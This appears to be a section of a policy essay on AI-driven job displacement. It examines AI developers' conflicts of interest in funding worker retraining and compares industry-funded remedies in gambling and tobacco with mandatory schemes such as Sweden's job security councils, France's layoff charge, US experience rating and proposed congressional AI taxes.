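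Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, makes the same objection to sectoral programmes, that they may change who gets the good jobs without adding any. The programmes can still be worth funding if they give low-paid workers a chance at careers that employers would otherwise have reserved for graduates. Training does increase employment when firms have vacancies they cannot fill. If a hospital has been looking for a radiographer for a year, training one fills a job that would have stayed empty. But this works only until the shortage ends, which is another reason why a small programme can succeed where a large one fails.

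Thorbecke, in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". That is a fair description of many ordinary public courses, but not of Year Up. Thorbecke's own argument, that retraining has to lead to jobs, is stronger. She wants governments to spend more and raise pay in care and education, where people may still prefer to deal with a person. Such spending would create jobs for trainees, which retraining alone cannot do.

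The limit applies to government courses as much as to OpenAI's. Companies that adopt AI can partly avoid it by reserving jobs before the training starts. An AI developer has few jobs of its own to offer, so to provide more it must pay for new ones, as Anthropic is doing with Claude Corps.

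## What conflicts of interest do the companies have?

Retraining is the right help for some displaced workers, but others would be better served by money or a job. A company has a conflict of interest when it chooses which kind of help to offer and would earn more from one option than from the others. Its managers may be sincere, but workers cannot verify that, so they have good reason to look at what the company stands to gain.

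### Sales that replace workers

A developer earns more when its customers use more AI, whatever they use it for. Suppose the developer in the earlier example charges an insurer $40,000 a year for each clerk its system replaces, but only $2,000 for each clerk who stays and uses its AI assistant. With 100 clerks, it would earn $4 million a year from replacing them and $200,000 from assisting them, so its sales staff would have little reason to talk the insurer out of layoffs.

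Developers can reply that assistants have a much larger market. At those prices, 20 assisted workers bring in as much revenue as one replaced worker, and there may well be 20 jobs that AI can help with for each one it can take over. Anthropic writes that it is not seeking displacement. It urges customers to retrain and redeploy staff, and to decide in advance how to use the time AI saves instead of cutting jobs by default. But a customer that ignores this advice pays the same price as one that follows it. A discount for firms that kept their staff would give customers a financial reason to follow the advice, though the developer would have to check who was still employed.

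Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined $725 billion on AI in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job are now funding*. That is about $2 billion a day. RAISE US hopes to collect $1 billion from dozens of donors over several years, which equals about 12 hours of the four companies' AI spending. The companies can earn back what they spend only if customers buy a lot of AI, and for many customers, wages are the largest cost they could cut to pay for it.

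### Courses that also win customers

A developer that teaches people to use its own product is also advertising it. The nonprofits that host Claude Corps fellows get free credits for Claude, and some will presumably start paying when the credits run out. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the same pattern in universities. Free cloud computing gives researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but may steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform. Once an organisation has built its data, routines and staff skills around one system, switching to another is expensive. The paper reviews other people's research and does not measure how often this happens.

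In the companies' defence, workers need to learn the tools that employers use, and the maker of a tool usually knows it best. A clerk who has learned to check one AI system's work can probably check another's. A company that funds training at a college could remove doubt about its motives by letting the college choose which products to teach.

Hanna, Park and Song (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled By Trump's Plan To 'Upskill' Workers*, object to the emphasis on skills because they think it makes AI adoption look inevitable and blames workers who lose their jobs for "not keeping up". They also argued that AI could not do the jobs firms were cutting. That claim has become harder to defend since August 2025, but their point about blame does not depend on it. If an insurer abolishes 200 clerical posts, the clerks lose their jobs because of the insurer's decision, not because they failed to take a course.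 A company that describes the problem as a lack of skills draws attention away from that decision.

### Cheap remedies and expensive ones

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, including $2 billion from systems that replace workers. A one-off $100 million training programme would cost it 1% of a year's revenue. A 1% levy on revenue would cost it $100 million every year, and more as sales grew. A rule that delayed the sale of those systems by six months would cost it $1 billion in revenue. If the company ranked these remedies by their cost to itself, it would prefer the training programme and like the delay least, regardless of what workers needed.

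Anthropic's policy framework only partly fits this pattern. For its most severe scenario, it lists higher taxes on capital gains and levies on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. These could cost the company a lot. But the list also includes broad consumption taxes, which ordinary shoppers would mostly pay, and Anthropic has not chosen among the options. In May 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government for redistribution, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. By the earlier royalty calculation, 3% would cover displaced clerks' lost pay if about 8% of AI spending replaced workers. Anthropic has not yet turned his suggestion into a proposal.

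Companies have no power to tax, but they could start paying displaced workers as quickly as they could start a training course. General Electric's workers preferred a lump sum to retraining. RAISE US's plans for wage insurance therefore count in its favour, because they would give workers cash, which developers cannot use to sell their products.

### Who holds the evidence?

Developers' records of what customers ask AI to do could give early warning of displacement. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude across occupations and industries. It accepts that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story", and wants governments to require AI developers, including itself, to report on how customers use AI and what happens to their workforces.

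Until then, each developer decides what to count and can stop publishing when it likes. A developer could truthfully report that 60% of its AI's use in insurance "assists" a person, even if insurers had halved the number of people being assisted. Amazon's changing measures of training show how easily a company can choose a flattering figure.

Usage records also leave out the customer's payroll. A customer such as an insurer could compare its AI bill with its staff numbers, but has little reason to publish the result. A government statistical agency could make the comparison across thousands of firms and keep each one's records confidential. That would address the AI companies' reasonable worry about exposing their customers' secrets.

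### What corporate giving can buy

Goodwill is most valuable to a company when it is about to sell shares or when legislators are about to vote on a law it dislikes. If a $100 million pledge raised the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain $500 million. The timing of a gift can't prove its motive, and a well-timed gift still helps people if the company has to keep paying. But researchers have found that some corporate charity follows political interests.

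In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied the grants listed in the tax returns of large American companies' charitable foundations. They identified the issues each company lobbied on and the members of Congress whose committees handled those issues. Committee membership changes, so a politician can matter to a company in one Congress and not in the next. This let the researchers compare a foundation's giving to the same district at different times, which rules out a constant preference for that area as the explanation.

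Corporate foundations gave more to charities in a politician's district when that politician's committees handled more issues that mattered to their company. When a politician left Congress, giving to charities in the district fell and later recovered. Campaign contributions from companies' political action committees (PACs) followed the same pattern. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant as a similar charity without one.

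The researchers then estimated how much of the charitable giving was political. When a politician's committees covered 10% more of a company's issues, its PAC contributions rose by about 6.37% and its foundation's giving by about 0.40%. If PAC contributions are entirely political, and a committee seat equally increases the usefulness of both kinds of payment, the political share of charity is 0.40 ÷ 6.37, or 6.3%. That share of the $18 billion American companies gave in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times annual PAC contributions. Other versions of the calculation put the share as high as 15.9%. Even at that share, at least five-sixths of corporate giving would have had no political purpose, and the study does not measure what companies got in return.

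Charities can also influence regulators on a donor's behalf. US agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules, and may trust a charity's comment more than a company's. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments made between 2003 and 2016 with foundation grants. A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it a grant the year before. Grantees' comments were also more similar to the company's than other charities' comments were. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

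Bertrand and colleagues cannot fully tell whether companies are buying these opinions or helping charities that already agree with them to speak up. Either way, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant will think the company has more independent support than it does.

In some of their case studies, companies seem to have bought a group's support. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch filed comments that supported weaker energy-efficiency goals and were copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state commission cited the comments and cut the goals by 90%. Peabody, the coal company that later paid towards Patriot's retirees, stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after it criticised coal. "We only give money to our friends", the company reportedly explained.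 These cases are unusually clear and came to light through journalists and the NAACP itself, so they do not show how common the practice is.

RAISE US gives AI companies a similar opportunity, because governors can take credit for pilots that the companies paid for and also sign or veto state AI bills. This is a reason to watch how the participating governors treat such bills, but it isn't evidence that any of them has done the companies a favour.

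### What have AI companies lobbied for?

AI companies do not all lobby for the same policies. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for national rules that would override at least some state AI laws. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for the next ten years. The proposal could have blocked state limits on software that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss people. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

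The companies have also funded opposing sides in elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It favours light national rules and opposes candidates who want stricter state ones. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. Meta set up its own political groups to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI.

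These fights were mostly about safety and whether the states or the federal government should make the rules, not about severance pay or taxes. They still affect workers, because states have moved faster than Congress to require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI. A company that funds a state's retraining pilot while trying to limit that state's power to regulate AI has a conflict of interest that the pilot's results cannot remove. Anthropic's record is better here, although supporting safety rules costs it less than a tax on its sales would.

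### Gambling firms and the charity they paid for

British gambling companies spent about two decades funding help for people harmed by gambling before the government made them pay a fixed share. Their regulator required each operator to give something every year to research, prevention or treatment, but had no power to set the amount. The main recipient was the charity GambleAware. The target for donations was £10 million a year, or 0.1% of what operators kept after paying out winnings, according to the Gambling Commission.

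| Year | System | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | Voluntary donations to GambleAware | £9.6 million |
| 2023/24 | Voluntary donations to GambleAware | £49.5 million |
| 2025/26 | Statutory levy | Just under £120 million |

Voluntary contributions from gambling operators grew fivefold in five years, so companies do sometimes pay when no law requires it. But GambleAware reported that the four largest operators gave 94% of the 2023/24 total. All the others together gave about £2.9 million.

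In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport gave two main reasons for replacing the donations. Many operators were not paying their fair share, and people believed that the industry influenced how charities used the money, which damaged trust in the charities' services. The department described this influence as a perception and did not try to prove it.

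*Agnogenic practices* (van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) analysed three youth education programmes funded by the gambling industry and found that they used evidence in ways that tend to create ignorance or doubt. *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) examined a well-known "responsible gambling" campaign from the Senet Group, which claimed to be an industry watchdog although the industry had set it up and paid for it. When the group dissolved in 2020, the main gambling trade body took over the campaign.

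Since April 2025, gambling operators have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of their takings, with the highest rate for online gambling. Public bodies now spend 20% of the money on research, 30% on prevention and 50% on treatment, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. In an article it placed in PoliticsHome, the trade body had said it would welcome a compulsory levy if it was independent and charged betting shops and casinos less. Yet when the government proposed a method of charging, only 24% of the industry respondents who answered the question agreed with it, compared with 60% of public health and treatment providers. Some companies fairly complained that they would pay twice because they held several licences. Even so, the gap shows why a promise to pay a "fair share" means little without a specific rate.

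The change also had drawbacks. SBC News (2026) reported that TalkBanStop, a free service that combined blocking software with support sessions, closed after the health office in charge of prevention decided not to fund Gamban, one of the service's partners, because Gamban was a limited company. GambleAware warned that splitting the work among separate public bodies could break up a system that charities had spent years building. If a government replaced RAISE US with a levy, it would need to keep paying for any pilots that worked while the new system started up.

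### Tobacco money, with and without tobacco control

Tobacco companies paid for two American campaigns against youth smoking but controlled only one, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke" on television from 1998 to 2002. The rival "truth" campaign began in 2000 and attacked the industry's marketing. An independent foundation ran it with money that tobacco companies had to pay under a 1998 legal settlement with the states.

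*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) surveyed school students in seven communities three times between 2000 and 2002, and 16,327 completed every round. The table compares students who often remembered seeing a campaign with those who rarely or never did. It covers only students who did not smoke at the start. The first result is further limited to those who had no plans to smoke.

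| Campaign | Odds of planning to smoke soon | Odds of starting to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| "Think. Don't Smoke" (company control) | 76% higher | No significant difference |
| "truth" (independent control) | 52% lower | 25% lower |

This does not prove that the company's advertisements made anyone want to smoke, because teenagers already curious about cigarettes may have noticed them more. Fewer than 7% of students remembered seeing them often, and students at low risk of smoking held somewhat stronger anti-smoking views if they recalled the company's campaign. One of the researchers also worked for the foundation behind "truth", which is a conflict of interest in the other direction. The safest conclusion is that the company's campaign did little to prevent smoking, while the independent one probably did some good.

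Philip Morris's youth programmes also had a narrower goal than public health campaigns, which wanted people never to start smoking. The programmes' head admitted in court that they aimed to delay smoking until 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* describes industry documents indicating that the companies tracked press coverage and their image, but never tested whether fewer young people smoked. An AI developer would be making the same choice if it counted certificates and favourable headlines but not workers' earnings.

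### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers have much less reason than tobacco companies to want their mitigation programmes to fail. A successful anti-smoking campaign reduces tobacco sales, but a successful course for a dismissed clerk doesn't reduce an AI developer's sales and may even help the developer by making automation less unpopular. The comparison fits better when the remedy is slower adoption, which would directly reduce developers' sales.

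The workers harmed by AI displacement are not the customers. A gambler can stop betting and a smoker can quit, though many find it very hard, but a claims clerk replaced by an AI system has no purchase to cancel. AI also does a great deal of good, so a government would not want to minimise its use as it does with cigarettes. Britain could collect its gambling levy through licences that every operator already needed, while an AI developer needs no equivalent licence to sell office software.

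### Do the safeguards work?

GambleAware tried several of the safeguards that people now recommend for AI programmes. It removed industry representatives from its board, set rules for accepting donations and paid universities to do independent research. According to its final report (GambleAware, 2026), critics still doubted its independence, and in February 2022 NHS England told it that they would no longer jointly fund specialist clinics. GambleAware thinks much of the criticism was unfair, and it had campaigned for the levy that led to its closure. But almost all its donations came from four companies, which could still decide each year how much to give after industry representatives had left the board.

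RAISE US's policy lab refuses corporate money. This is a stronger safeguard than a new board, as long as foundations keep funding the lab and it can get honest data from the companies' pilots.

Union seats help only if the union can block a decision and doesn't depend on the company for money. Fiat Chrysler's illegal payments to union officials are a severe example of company money compromising a union, and the NAACP cases show that legal grants can create dependence too. The American Federation of Teachers takes money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for its AI academy. It may be as willing to oppose them as before, but its members could judge this more easily if it published the terms of the funding and had other money ready in case the companies withdrew.

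Outside researchers can report unfavourable findings, but a company that funds them can avoid such findings by choosing what they study. A leaked 1994 budget from the Mobil oil company's foundation, which Bertrand and colleagues reproduce in part, includes a paragraph on "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants. One grant was $12,500 for a Harvard centre on risk analysis, which the foundation expected to influence future environmental rules. Even if the centre's research was sound, Mobil could fund researchers whose work suited it and not others. AI researchers also often need the companies' models and computing power, and Marciniak warns that researchers without their own may be unable to check the companies' claims. It would help to have an independent panel choose the projects and to guarantee access to models for researchers whose findings the company disliked.

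The studies of corporate giving were possible because American tax law requires foundations to list their grants. But the researchers had to match those lists with lobbying records, committee seats and thousands of comments, and their findings came out years after the grants were made. Disclosure works faster if both the payer and the recipient must report the money at the time it matters, such as when a charity comments on an AI bill. RAISE US falls some way short of that standard because it does not publish what each donor has promised.

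### Would a company that slowed down alone only lose its market?

Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to those that do not. If so, asking one developer for restraint would be pointless, even if that developer were sincere. Suppose two developers each supply 50 insurers, and one stops selling its system for replacing clerks. If all 50 of its customers switch to the rival, it loses the revenue and the clerks still lose their jobs.

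The argument is strongest when the two products are nearly identical and switching is easy. Switching is often hard, for the reasons Marciniak gives. If 10 of the 50 insurers stayed because moving their data and retraining their staff would cost too much, the decision would protect their clerks for a while. A developer whose system is six months ahead of its rivals' could also delay selling the most disruptive features for part of that time. It would lose money, but it would give workers and colleges a few months to prepare.

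Competition is also a much weaker excuse for not paying. If the developer added 1% to its $40,000 price to fund help for workers, the insurer would save $19,600 a year on each clerk instead of $20,000. Some customers might leave over $400, but most would probably find changing systems too much trouble. The developer could also pay the 1% out of its profits and keep the price the same.

Anthropic's answer to the problem is a uniform rule, and two historical cases support it. The longshore agreement covered employers along the whole Pacific coast, so none could gain by refusing to pay. Coal companies outside the union contract, however, could undercut those inside it. Competitors that agree to hold back sales risk breaking competition law, so AI developers would struggle to make such a bargain privately and need a government to make the rule.

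Competition does not seem to explain why Anthropic would support limits on the pace of displacement only when unemployment reaches about 10%, because a company that slows down alone loses customers at 4% unemployment too. Anthropic could reply that slower adoption also delays AI's benefits, and that the delay is worth accepting only when the economy can no longer absorb the job losses. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about trade-offs made by a company that would lose revenue if adoption slowed.

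The framework also refers to rules "at the firm level", which suggests that they would apply mainly to employers. Regulating employers has a practical advantage, since a limit on American developers would not stop an insurer from using a foreign or free model. It would also leave Anthropic's customers with most of the paperwork and penalties, although Anthropic would lose sales too. If a legislature proposes such a rule before unemployment reaches 10%, Anthropic's response will show whether its support for acting together extends to a law that costs it money.

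## What happens when firms must pay by rule?

Under a uniform rule of the kind Anthropic says it wants, a firm cannot choose whether to pay, how much or to whom. Some countries already apply such rules to layoffs. Swedish employers pay into funds that they run jointly with unions, large French firms pay for each job they cut, and American employers often pay more unemployment tax after they lay people off. All three systems charge the firms that adopt AI. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed taxes that would also fall on AI developers, but none has become law.

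### Sweden's job security councils

Most employees in Sweden have a collective agreement that entitles them to help if their employer dismisses them for lack of work, according to *Between Jobs* (2015), from the Swedish research institute SNS. Nonprofit organisations called job security councils provide the help. The best known are TRR, which has served white-collar workers in private firms since 1974, and TSL, which has served blue-collar workers since 2004. Employers' associations and unions govern them jointly, so no single company can shut the programme down or choose which of its former staff get help.

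In Sweden, advisers often start helping workers during their notice period. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was often much slower. Sweden can move faster partly because nobody has to prove what caused the layoff.

Swedish employers contribute about 0.3% of payroll to the job security councils, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils* by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD. At that rate, an insurer with 1,000 staff on $60,000 each would pay $180,000 a year. It would pay the same whether it dismissed nobody or 200 clerks, so the charge doesn't discourage layoffs, but it gives the insurer no reason to hide them or dispute their cause.

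The councils pool employers' contributions, much as insurance does. If the insurer lays off 20 people in a typical year, its contribution comes to $9,000 for each of them. If it lays off 200, the contribution comes to $900 each, and the council has to rely on money from employers that are not cutting jobs. The pool could run short if AI led most insurers and banks to dismiss clerks at the same time.

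Workers pay for some of this themselves, because negotiators count the contribution as part of the year's pay rise. But the sums are much larger than any AI company has pledged. Americans earn roughly $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the Swedish rate would raise about $36 billion a year in the United States, more than 200 times what RAISE US first planned to spend annually.

### Do the councils get people back to work?

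More than 85% of displaced workers in Sweden find a new job within a year, the best result in the OECD. Government Executive (2017) takes this figure from an OECD report that attributes the result mainly to the councils. Apolitical, a publication for civil servants, puts the rate at 80% for blue-collar workers, compared with about 50% for displaced workers in the United States and Canada. About half return to a job at the same skill level, while 24% find more skilled work and 17% less skilled work.

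Many of these people would probably have found work without a council, but these figures do not show how many. *Reconsidering the cost of job loss* (Cederlöf, 2024) uses Sweden's rule that employers should dismiss the newest staff first, which makes some workers much more likely to lose their jobs than very similar colleagues. Workers who lost their jobs in small layoffs recovered their earnings completely, and only mass layoffs caused permanent losses. SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023) reports that earnings fall by 20% in the year after a mass layoff and that the damage lasts for many years. Sweden's councils therefore do not fully protect people when many lose their jobs at once, as could happen in a sudden wave of automation.

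The councils' entry rules allow a fairer test. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) studied blue-collar workers close to the eligibility threshold, much as the wage insurance research compared Americans just over and just under 50. However, this method covers only people with short service, so it does not show how much a council helps a clerk who has spent 20 years at one insurer. Kammarkollegiet, the agency in charge of a newer public version of the service, used a before-and-after comparison in its official follow-up, which is weaker evidence.

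Coverage is uneven too. OECD's *Back to Work* praises the speed of Swedish help but finds "remarkable inequalities" in how the country treats different workers. Cronert, Laun and colleagues report in *The New Mosaic of Income Security in Sweden* that benefits under collective agreements do not reach about one in ten blue-collar workers in the private sector and one in four white-collar workers. *Insurances against job loss and disability* also describes a lump-sum severance grant that workers can get only once they reach a set age.

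### What Sweden added in 2022

In 2022 Sweden's employers won more flexible dismissal rules, and workers got more help with changing jobs in return. Ennerberg and Lee (2024), in *Parternas omställningsorganisationer i det nya arbetsmarknadspolitiska landskapet*, describe how the reform also gave the councils a larger role in public policy. Like the Pacific longshoremen, Swedish unions secured benefits in exchange for a rule change that employers wanted, but in Sweden taxpayers covered a large part of the cost.

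The main addition was a public grant for adults studying in mid-career. It replaces 80% of pay, up to 5,275 kronor a week, for a year of full-time study, or longer for people over 40 (Seim and Fredriksson, 2024). Someone who earns 6,000 kronor a week gets 4,800, while someone who earns 10,000 reaches the cap and gets only 53% of their pay. A well-paid programmer would therefore give up much more than a clerk.

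A job security council advises on whether the course is suitable, but a state agency, CSN, decides. Neither the employer nor the companies that sell AI choose the course. But applicants must be between 27 and 62 and have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, so a graduate who cannot find a first job does not qualify.

The launch went badly. Ratio's *Omställningsstudiestödet*, based on 27 interviews with people involved, finds that applicants waited a very long time for decisions. It attributes the delays to a short preparation period, a lack of supporting systems, complicated rules and a high share of ineligible applications. Sweden struggled despite decades of experience helping displaced workers, so a new American fund would probably need at least a year of preparation before taking applications from large numbers of people.

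### France's charge for each lost job

France requires large companies to pay when their layoffs harm an area, and the money is spent mainly on that area. Since 2002, companies with at least 1,000 employees have had to help "revitalise" an area if their layoffs are large enough to disrupt its labour market. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, decides whether the duty applies and negotiates an agreement with the company.

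Under France's Labour Code, the company must normally contribute at least twice the monthly minimum wage for each job it cuts, or roughly €3,600. For 200 clerks, that is €720,000. If the company fails to sign an agreement in time, it owes the Treasury double the minimum contribution. This default discourages delay, because a company that drags out the talks pays more and loses its say over how the money is spent. The prefect can accept less from a firm that cannot afford the full amount.

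The money usually funds loans, grants or advice for local businesses that plan to hire. The dismissed clerks have no special claim to the new jobs, although French law gives them separate rights to severance pay and help finding work.

Officials record results by counting the jobs that supported businesses create, often against a target close to the number lost. The count can include jobs that would have existed anyway, such as two hires a bakery had already planned. Two months' minimum wage is also very little compared with the cost of employing someone for years. It may persuade a business to hire sooner or to choose one town over another, but it is unlikely to create a lasting job by itself. The French counts have no comparison group, so officials cannot use them to separate additional jobs from those that were already planned, brought forward or moved from another town.

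### An American tax that rises with layoffs

US unemployment insurance comes closer to charging each employer for the layoffs it makes. States set an employer's tax rate partly by how much its former workers have collected in benefits, a method called experience rating.

Suppose an insurer dismisses 200 clerks, and each draws $400 a week in unemployment benefits for 20 weeks. The benefits cost $1.6 million, or $8,000 per clerk. If experience rating were complete, the insurer's tax would rise until the insurer had repaid the full amount.

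In practice, states cap the rate and tax only part of each salary. The lowest taxable amount in any state is $7,000 per worker, which would give the insurer a taxable payroll of $5.6 million for its 800 remaining staff. If its rate rose from 2% to a maximum of 5.4%, it would pay an extra $190,400 a year. If the state looked back only three years when setting rates, the insurer would pay about $571,000 extra in total. Other employers would cover the remaining $1.03 million, or 64% of the cost.

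A firm already paying the maximum unemployment insurance tax rate pays nothing extra for its next layoff, so the system subsidises that layoff. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that such subsidies accounted for roughly 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs. States could reduce the subsidy by taxing more of each salary, as Washington State does, or by raising their maximum rates.

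Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer studied Washington State's switch from a single unemployment insurance tax rate to experience rating in the 1980s. They found that employers passed most of the average tax in their industry on to workers through lower pay. But an employer could pass on much less of the extra tax caused by its own record, presumably because its rivals did not have to pay it. Workers also claimed benefits less often, and the state denied more claims. The rise in denials is a concern because employers that pay for each successful claim have a reason to contest claims.

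### The case for a layoff tax

The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole made the theoretical case for going further in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008). A firm that dismisses someone saves a salary, while a public fund pays the unemployment benefits. Because the firm ignores that cost, it dismisses too many people. In their simplest model, the government should charge the firm a layoff tax equal to the benefits its former worker will receive. A firm that pays the tax can dismiss anyone it likes without a court reviewing its reasons.

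At $8,000 a clerk, the tax would not stop an insurer from buying an AI system that saved $20,000 a year per clerk, because the insurer would recover the tax in under five months. If the system saved only $2,000 a year per clerk, the insurer would need four years to recover the tax and might prefer to move the clerk to other work or wait for a retirement. The tax therefore mainly discourages layoffs that save the employer little.

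Blanchard and Tirole also explain why the right tax may differ from this benchmark. A firm close to bankruptcy cannot pay, and a high charge might cause it to fail. Employers may also avoid hiring people they think they might later have to dismiss. An insurer that expects AI to do junior clerks' work within two years would have one more reason not to hire a graduate now.

That side effect is serious, because the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young people whom firms did not hire. Firms pay no layoff tax on a vacancy they never open. A new insurer that starts out with AI and no clerks would also owe nothing, even if it took so many customers from an older insurer that the older one had to lay off staff and pay the tax itself.

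The tax also misses developers almost entirely. In the example, the insurer owes $1.6 million for 200 clerks. The developer collects $8 million a year for the system that replaced them and owes nothing, because it has not dismissed anyone. The developer might have to lower its price if the tax made insurers less willing to buy, but the more the system saves insurers, the smaller that cut would need to be.

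### Four proposals in Congress

Developers do not pay much through the ordinary tax system either. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they owe no federal corporate income tax. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that revenue would shrink if AI replaced many workers. Ramzanali sorts possible taxes by who would pay them. For example, employers would pay a layoff tax, while AI companies and their business customers would pay a token tax.

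Four members of Congress have published detailed plans, all of which mainly charge technology companies. They are Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats; Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent; and Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee.

| Sponsor | What the plan would tax | What the money would pay for | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
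| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Higher unemployment benefits, paid routes into jobs, support for small businesses | Introduced in September without co-sponsors |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue of large AI companies | New jobs in building, infrastructure and care | Introduced in August with two other House members |
| Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing | Introduced in June, with no co-sponsors by late September |
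| Wyden | Data centre operators | Help for affected workers and communities | Draft text released in October |

Kelly's bill would create an AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, about 40 times the total promised to RAISE US, and repay the Treasury from the three taxes. Unemployment insurance would have to replace at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). A clerk who had earned $60,000 a year would therefore receive at least $22,500 over 26 weeks out of work. At that cost, the initial $30 billion would cover 1.3 million people, or more if existing state taxes kept paying part of each benefit. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of how much the taxes would raise. The bill's supporters include the Teamsters union and the head of RAISE US, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders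 and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

The tax columnist Andrew Leahey points out that the AI-use tax in Kelly's bill charges for "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey 2026). A decision letter that saves a clerk an hour's work could fit into one unit, while a five-megabyte picture for a birthday card would count as about 500. The tax would then fall most heavily on images and video, regardless of how many jobs they replaced.

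Casar's tax is simpler. A large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would increase if it rose further. So the bill, unlike Anthropic's policy framework, would make companies pay something straight away. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year.

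That $300 million would pay for 5,000 jobs at $60,000 each, before any other costs. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes grants to states, cities, unions and others for work such as building houses and caring for children and older people. The grants would create vacancies, which training cannot do. But an insurance clerk may be unwilling or unable to work on a building site, and the programme would have to avoid paying for jobs that cities already planned to fill.

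Casar also tries to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company using such a model would pay only if it did so to reduce workforce costs. This raises the same problem of proof as TAA. An insurer could argue that it adopted the model to settle claims faster and that its clerks left for other reasons.

Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public half of each large AI company. It covers firms with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses. Each would issue new shares to the government until the government held 50%. If a company had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. Whenever the company later issued more shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the government an equal number.

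Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour, and none could own shares in an affected AI company. The fund's representatives on company boards could put workers' welfare ahead of profit, so this is the only one of the four plans that would give the public a direct say over how developers behave. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, so a company that slowed down alone could still lose customers to its rivals, even though the fund would own half of each large company.

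The fund could spend an amount equal to 5% of its value each year, or $50 billion if its shares were worth $1 trillion. But the bill does not require the fund to sell shares, and companies that make no profit are unlikely to pay dividends, so it is unclear where the cash would come from at first. Displaced workers would have no special claim to the money, because it is for the whole population.

Wyden's plan separates the help from the tax more clearly than the others. The help is in the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would strengthen unemployment insurance and reserve its "transition wages" for people who lose work to AI. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would also create an allowance for jobseekers whom unemployment insurance does not cover, such as gig workers. That could help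 graduates too, if they qualify. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and two other senators support the bill.

Wyden's other draft would tax data centre operators and remove several of their tax breaks. Faivre and Cen observe that electricity and water are easy to meter, but it is much harder to tell how much of a data centre's electricity is used for AI. Data centres also do work that replaces few clerks, such as streaming films. The tax is therefore better suited to addressing the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours than to addressing job losses.

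Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. At least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley, has called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". A House bill from one Democrat and one Republican would instead give employers a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

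### Who would really pay?

A company that pays a tax may pass the cost on to others. If a developer raised its $40,000 price by 3% to cover Casar's tax, the insurer would pay another $1,200 a year for each clerk replaced. A hospital that used AI to help its nurses would also pay 3% more. As the developer's customers, both would bear the tax, and the insurer might pass its share on through higher premiums or lower pay. The Washington State findings suggest that companies can pass on a tax more easily when all their competitors pay it too, which is also why a uniform rule is fairer between companies.

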